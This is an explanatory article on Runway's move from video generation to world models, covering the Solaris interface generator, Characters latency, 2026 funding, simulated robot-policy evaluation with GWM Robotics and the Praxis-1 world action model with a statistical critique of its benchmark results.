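Solaris generates the interface of an app or website frame by frame, in response to clicks and drags. In an example from Runway's *Introducing Solaris* (2026), a shopper starts with a photograph of herself and drags a shirt onto it to try it on. A language model interprets each action and writes the prompts that steer the video model, so the same drag across an X-ray of a hand can zoom in on the wrist or measure the hand. Alaluf and colleagues compared Solaris with interfaces that Claude Opus 5 coded from the same pictures and requests. In about 7,500 judgments by 250 people, Solaris won 62% to 25% on following the instruction and 72% to 21% on natural behaviour, with the rest ties. Runway ran this study itself, and the published examples suit a video model. In one, the camera pans from a lighthouse balcony to the waves below. A tax form would be harder,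 since Solaris has trouble keeping text stable and legible. The unsolved problems its developers list also include convincing but wrong information, loss of coherence in long sessions, and the need to work with screen readers.

Runway Characters, the product that grew out of GWM Avatars, turns a single picture into a character that talks with the user. The system generates four frames at a time, which at 24 frames per second allows 167 milliseconds per batch. Removing the noise takes 151 milliseconds and converting the result into pixels takes 119. Running these steps in sequence would take too long, so Runway uses separate hardware for each and converts one batch while it generates the next. Each frame then takes about 37 milliseconds. In the session that Runway measured, the character began to respond 1.75 seconds after the user stopped speaking, of which the voice agent took 1,185 milliseconds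 and the video 567. The network adds roughly another 400 milliseconds, so the user waits more than two seconds. Runway claims that long conversations cause no loss of quality, but it has published no figures for this. Characters achieves only part of the 2023 aim of simulating people, because the world model generates a face to match the speech while a separate voice agent produces the reply.

### Funding and the new slogan

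When Runway raised money in June 2023, it described its purpose as creative tools for artists. On 10 February 2026 it announced another $315 million, in a round led by the investment firm General Atlantic, with NVIDIA, AMD Ventures and Adobe Ventures also investing, among others. In *New Funding to Scale World Simulation*, Runway's chief executive, Valenzuela (2026), called world models "the most transformative technology of our time" and wrote that the money would pay for pretraining the next generation of them. SiliconANGLE's *World model startup Runway closes $315M funding round* (2026) cites a reported valuation of $5.3 billion, up from more than $3 billion the previous April. Eight days after Runway's announcement, World Labs (2026) announced $1 billion for its own world models, also with NVIDIA and AMD among the investors.

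Meanwhile, Runway had begun to sell its rivals' video models. In the summer of 2026, a banner above its GWM-1 announcement offered unlimited use of Seedance 2.5, the ByteDance model that came first in Gao and colleagues' physics test. Selling these models lets Runway keep customers who prefer them. It also suggests that Runway no longer expected its own video generators to be enough to keep those customers, which would give it another reason to invest in world models.

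By October, Runway's home page carried the slogan "Building Real-World Intelligence" and presented three platforms: a creative suite, a service that gives developers access to models from Runway "and other labs", and a robotics toolkit that runs on GWM-1. The page listed more than 60 million users for the creative suite but no figure for the robotics toolkit.

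## 2026: testing and controlling robots with video models

To teach a robot a task, engineers usually steer it by remote control, called teleoperation, and record its camera footage, joint movements and commands. An hour of teleoperation yields at most an hour of data, and the data suits one embodiment, meaning a robot body with its own joints, cameras and controls. Video of people handling objects is far more plentiful, which Runway's *Introducing Praxis-1* (2026) gives as the reason to build robot software on video models. According to Runway, people film and upload more of everyday life each day than any robot laboratory could collect by teleoperation.

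Testing a policy, the program that turns a robot's observations and instructions into movements, is also slow. A rollout is one run of the policy from start to finish, and on real hardware someone has to put every object back before the next one. Measuring a success rate of about 50% to within five percentage points takes almost 400 rollouts, or about 13 hours at two minutes each, and a developer may have dozens of versions of a policy to compare.

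Before it released Praxis-1, Runway offered several robotics services based on GWM-1. For simulated tests, GWM Robotics predicts the results of a policy's commands. For direct control, the model predicts the commands themselves from camera images and a task. Runway also offered synthetic training data, which expands a few real demonstrations into many by changing the objects or surroundings, and licences for customers who wanted to build their own policies on GWM-1.

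### Ranking policies without a robot

Chen, Leavitt and colleagues at Runway tested whether GWM Robotics could replace a real robot for evaluating policies. Runway published their study, *Accelerating Robot Policy Evaluation with General World Models*, on 27 February 2026. The real-robot results came from RoboArena, a benchmark that tests policies on physical robots with open-ended instructions such as putting a red cube in a green bowl. They chose eight policies, each of which controlled a single Franka Panda robot arm at a table.

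Each simulated rollout started from the images that began a real one. The policy chose a movement, GWM Robotics generated the resulting view, and the policy used that view to choose its next movement. This loop could run for up to 30 seconds, compared with eight seconds for Google's Veo Robotics. About ten people graded each of the 1,450 simulated rollouts for progress towards completing the instruction, giving more than 16,000 ratings. The policies' average scores in simulation had a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with their real scores, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

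Chen and colleagues also report a mean maximum rank violation (MMRV) of 0.033. This measures how much the simulator's ranking mistakes matter. For each policy i, it takes the largest real performance gap to any policy j that the simulator wrongly ranks against it, and then averages these gaps over all N policies:

MMRV = (1/N) Σ_i max_j |R_i − R_j|

R is the real score, and a policy with no ranking mistakes contributes zero. Suppose three policies have real scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, and the simulator swaps the first two. The largest gaps are 0.1, 0.1 and 0, which average to an MMRV of 0.067. If the simulator swapped the last two instead, the gaps would be 0, 0.3 and 0.3, and the MMRV would be 0.2.

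According to Chen and colleagues, an MMRV of 0.033 means that the worst ranking error between any two policies is negligible. But MMRV is an average, so with eight policies, one swapped pair could still differ by as much as 0.13. The simulation did identify the best and worst policies correctly, however, and among the other six it misranked only policies that perform similarly.

The correlation is less precise than it looks. The thousands of ratings make each policy's score more exact, but the correlation still rests on eight pairs of scores. Fisher's method gives a rough margin of error by converting the correlation r into

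z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3) for n policies. Here z is 1.83 and its standard error is 0.45, so the 95% interval for z runs from 0.96 to 2.71. Converted back, this is a correlation between roughly 0.74 and 0.99. Simulation at the low end of that range could still weed out bad policies, but it would often get close decisions wrong.

The same problem affects Runway's comparison with PolaRiS, which scans a real scene and rebuilds it in 3D. On the policy types both had tested, GWM Robotics reached a correlation of 0.986 and PolaRiS 0.98, and both ranked every policy correctly. After Fisher's transformation, the correlations differ by 0.18, which is less than half the standard error even if the subset had included all eight policies. GWM Robotics has a clearer advantage in convenience because it needs only starting images, while PolaRiS needs a scan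 and manual setup.

The policies also differed widely in quality, which raises the correlation. The best was a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5, and the worst was paligemma-binning. On RoboLab-120, a separate benchmark from NVIDIA, they succeed in 28.0% and 3.4% of attempts, respectively. Almost any reasonable simulator should separate them. A developer is more likely to be choosing between two versions of one policy that differ by a few points.

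A simulator can also rank policies perfectly and still give the wrong success rates. If it turns half of all failures into successes, policies that really succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time will score 60%, 70% and 80%. The correlation is 1 and the MMRV is 0, but the worst policy appears to succeed three times as often as it does. This could easily happen with GWM Robotics, because it is a variant of Gen-4.5, which Runway described as biased towards success. Chen and colleagues state that they tested rankings, not absolute success rates, and that absolute success rates still need work. Rankings are enough for choosing the best policy, but a warehouse operator deciding whether to install it needs to know how often the robot will drop things.

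One likely remedy is to train on failures. In *OpenWAM*, a Stanford project, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) repeatedly reset a conventional robot simulator to the same starting points and tried different actions, many of which failed. They then had video models predict the results of 16 action sequences from one starting point, and checked whether each prediction looked more like the true outcome of its own sequence than those of the other 15. This was true for 21.1% of predictions from a model trained only on demonstrations and 71.3% from a model trained on the alternative actions. Guessing would give about 6%.

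Jeon, Ye and colleagues, a group outside Runway, have since obtained a similar ranking result. In *Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation via Autoregressive Video World Models*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, they ran eight policies through 4,188 simulated rollouts. They replaced human graders with an AI judge that follows a marking scheme, which makes the method much cheaper to repeat. The scores had a correlation of 0.989 with the RoboArena leaderboard, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.94 to 0.998 by Fisher's method. This interval overlaps with Runway's, so the two studies don't settle which simulator is better, but together they make a good case that video models can rank policies on this kind of task.

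*GigaWorld-1* compares seven video world models to find out why some are better than others at testing robots. It uses more than 324,000 simulated rollouts, paired with real robot runs. Staying consistent over long rollouts and following the robot's commands faithfully mattered more than short-term visual realism. The models also needed robot-specific training in control, because pretraining on more video was not enough. Gen-4.5's visual quality is therefore a weaker advantage for Runway in robotics than in film-making.

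### How Praxis-1 controls a robot

Runway announced Praxis-1 on 30 September 2026 and released it on 11 November. It is a world action model (WAM), a robot policy that is built on a video model and predicts future video and the robot's actions together. The eight policies in the February study were instead vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a model pretrained on images and text.

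If a robot is told to put a cup on a tray, the model behind a VLA can recognise the cup and interpret the instruction, but it has to learn from scarce robot data how a gripper closes around a cup and lifts it. A video model has already learned from videos of many hands doing something similar. Those videos don't show which motor commands would make a particular robot do the same, so a WAM also needs robot data, but its developers hope it will need less.

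NVIDIA's *Pretrained to Imagine, Fine-Tuned to Act* gives three reasons for this hope. It is often easier to work out an action when the desired result is known, video models already connect words with physical changes, and a large amount of video may stop a policy from merely memorising a small robot dataset. The article calls these reasons hypotheses and notes that clean, matched comparisons with VLAs do not yet exist. It also illustrates the limits of a general video model with a test of Google's Veo 3.1. Given a picture of a robot arm beside a toaster and told to push the lever down, Veo produced a smooth, plausible movement but did not push the lever all the way. It also turned the robot's two-fingered gripper into a four-fingered hand.

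Praxis-1 is a diffusion model with 27 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. It produces robot commands as well as video. According to Spider's Web's *Roboty uczą się życia, oglądając filmy w internecie. Tak trzeba żyć* (2026), the model takes in an instruction, camera images and the positions of the robot's joints, then plans the next 1.6 seconds. After the robot moves, the model takes in new camera images and plans again. For example, the predicted video might show the gripper reaching a cup's handle, and the commands should produce that movement.

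Runway's *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) announced the release of the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the code for running and fine-tuning it, under a licence that allows commercial use. Outside laboratories can therefore test Praxis-1 on their own robots and tasks instead of judging it only from demonstration clips.

### Can web video replace robot video?

Runway's case for Praxis-1 depends heavily on one experiment. The company pretrained models on 10, 100 or 1,000 hours of either web video or teleoperated robot video, fine-tuned them, and measured how far from the target they placed an object. After 1,000 hours, the average error over 93 evaluation pairs was 16.1 cm with web video and 16.0 cm with robot video. Runway concluded that the amount of general video a model can train on becomes the limit on getting a good policy.

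In *Runway Praxis-1*, a Korean developers' forum post analyzing the announcement in detail, Park (2026) estimated the remaining values from Runway's chart. At 10 hours, the errors were about 18.2 cm for web video and 18.6 cm for robot video, with a standard error of about 1.1 cm for web video. Park also noted that the announcement does not identify the robot or the task, or state how much robot data went into fine-tuning.

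If both averages have independent standard errors of 1.1 cm, the difference between them has a standard error of about 1.6 cm, and its 95% interval extends roughly 3 cm in either direction. Either kind of video could therefore be better by more than the 2.1 cm improvement from using a hundred times more hours of web video, which is itself within the margin of error. The experiment is compatible with Runway's claim but far too imprecise to establish it. An average error of 16 cm is also large in practice, since many cups would end up beside the tray.

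There is other evidence that robot data still matters, although general video clearly helps. Yu and colleagues trained robot policies from different starting points and tested them on long tasks in simulation. Policies that predicted video first and derived their actions from it succeeded 20.0% of the time with no video pretraining, 68.4% when they started from a general video model, and 97.8% when that model had trained further on video of robots and people handling objects. The further training also changed the model to generate video in order, so the added footage may not explain all of the final improvement.

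NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 provides similar evidence. NVIDIA's *Beyond VLAs How World Action Models Reshape Robot Manipulation* reports that broader pretraining on action data raised the model's success rate on RoboLab from 28.1% to 36.8%, with the same later training recipe, data and computing power. The broader pretraining included labeled actions from several domains, and web video lacks such labels.

### Test results for Praxis-1

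RoboLab-120 has 120 simulated tasks, and Runway reports that Praxis-1 succeeded in 46.2% of 1,200 episodes, the best result for a WAM. On NVIDIA's full leaderboard it ranks fifth of 21 systems. These are the top five and the three rivals that Runway chose for its comparison:

| System | All tasks | Simple | Moderate | Complex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMP1 | 86.0% | 86.8% | 87.7% | 79.1% |
| SenseNova-RoboRSI | 57.1% | 59.4% | 56.2% | 50.6% |
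| Lakeside | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.1% | 42.4% |
| BiMind v0.5 | 49.2% | 51.6% | 52.6% | 32.4% |
| Praxis-1 | 46.2% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 40.0% |
| FLUX 3 Action | 42.9% | 49.1% | 39.2% | 28.2% |
| Cosmos3 Nano | 36.8% | 40.6% | 35.4% | 25.3% |
| π0.5 | 28.0% | 29.7% | 31.5% | 13.5% |

Praxis-1 scored 3.3 points higher overall than FLUX 3 Action, another WAM, but the 95% margin of error is about 4 points if the episodes are independent. Praxis-1 did slightly worse than FLUX on simple tasks. Its lead of almost 12 points on complex tasks is more convincing. On those tasks it also beat BiMind v0.5, which ranks above it overall. BiMind is a VLA, so Runway's statement that Praxis-1 outperforms every open-weight VLA is true only if BiMind's weights are not open.

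Praxis-1 also needs about 70 GB of graphics memory, according to the leaderboard, compared with 30 GB for BiMind and a little over 8 GB for π0.5. A smaller policy that works almost as well may be more practical for a robot that has to carry its own computer, or for a factory with a hundred robots.

Runway also fine-tuned Praxis-1 for Google's RT-1 robot, which was not in the model's training data. On SimplerEnv, which simulates tests originally run on real robots, Praxis-1 succeeded 80.0% of the time, against 52.4% for Google's original policy. This is good evidence that Praxis-1 can adapt to a new robot, but weaker evidence that WAMs are better than VLAs, because Google published the original policy in 2022 and a current VLA would be harder to beat.

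Tests on physical robots were much smaller. Spider's Web reports that Praxis-1 completed 88 of 100 attempts at simple tasks on a Franka FR3 arm, while FLUX 3 Action completed 80. With 100 attempts each, chance could explain the difference.

Noble Machines has tried the model on its legged humanoid, Standard Bots on its industrial arm, and Ultra on its two-armed warehouse robot. Noble Machines has the most specific results. Le Fil Robotique's *Le modèle d'action du monde Praxis-1 de Runway pour la robotique* (2026) reports that the robot learned from half an hour of examples to pick up wooden planks and place them in a container, succeeding in all 15 attempts. In 6 of 10 attempts, it cleared an untidy pile of planks it had not seen before. Learning a useful task from so little data would meaningfully reduce the work of collecting examples. But 6 successes in 10 attempts are compatible with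 a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, and Le Fil Robotique notes that the report gives no cycle times, so the robot may be much slower than a person.

NVIDIA invested in Runway, runs the RoboLab leaderboard, makes the competing Cosmos models and supplies the chips that Praxis-1 runs on. Runway is a founding member of the Cosmos Coalition, a group that promotes open world models for robots and other machines. It also worked with NVIDIA and the warehouse-robotics company Berkshire Grey on GWM Robotics. By November, Runway's robotics page featured Praxis-1 as its first release, and the older menu of GWM-1 services was gone.

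### Do robots need world models?

A workshop at the 2026 robotics conference CoRL used this question as its title and gave *OpenWAM* its award for best position paper. The answer depends partly on whether the robot needs the predicted video while it works or only benefits from learning to predict video beforehand.

Yu and colleagues compared a policy that generates video and actions together, with each influencing the other, with one that predicts them separately. On the long simulated tasks, the first succeeded 96.6% of the time and the second 97.0%. Using predicted video to choose actions did not improve the robot's performance, although training on video had improved it greatly. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* describes a policy, VLA-JEPA, that goes further. It learns to predict upcoming frames during training and then discards the world model, so prediction requires no extra computation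 on the robot.

But predicted video can make the rest of the system easier to reuse. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues adapted a video predictor to four new simulated tasks and left the component that converts video into actions unchanged. The combination succeeded 94.0% of the time, about the same as the 93.0% for policies trained fully on each task. This worked only when the action component had learned from many alternative actions and did not receive the instruction, so it had to follow the video. The video predictor was still trained on demonstrations with recorded actions, and nobody has yet shown the same result with web video alone.

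AMP1 leads RoboLab with 86.0%, almost twice Praxis-1's score. NVIDIA lists AMP1 as an agentic language model, not a WAM, which suggests that robots can perform well without a video model, at least in simulation. AMP1 also receives depth measurements, which Praxis-1 does not, so the difference in scores may not come only from using language instead of video. NVIDIA's article on WAMs predicts that they will become a second major approach alongside VLAs, and that a hybrid of the two will probably win.

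O'Shei (2026), in *Runway bets on video pretraining and open weights for robotics*, considers it an open question whether WAMs will cope when unexpected contact makes the predicted video wrong, for example when a cup slips in the gripper. Replanning helps only if the robot checks its cameras in time. A robot that carried out a full 1.6-second plan before checking them would not detect the slip until the cup had fallen.
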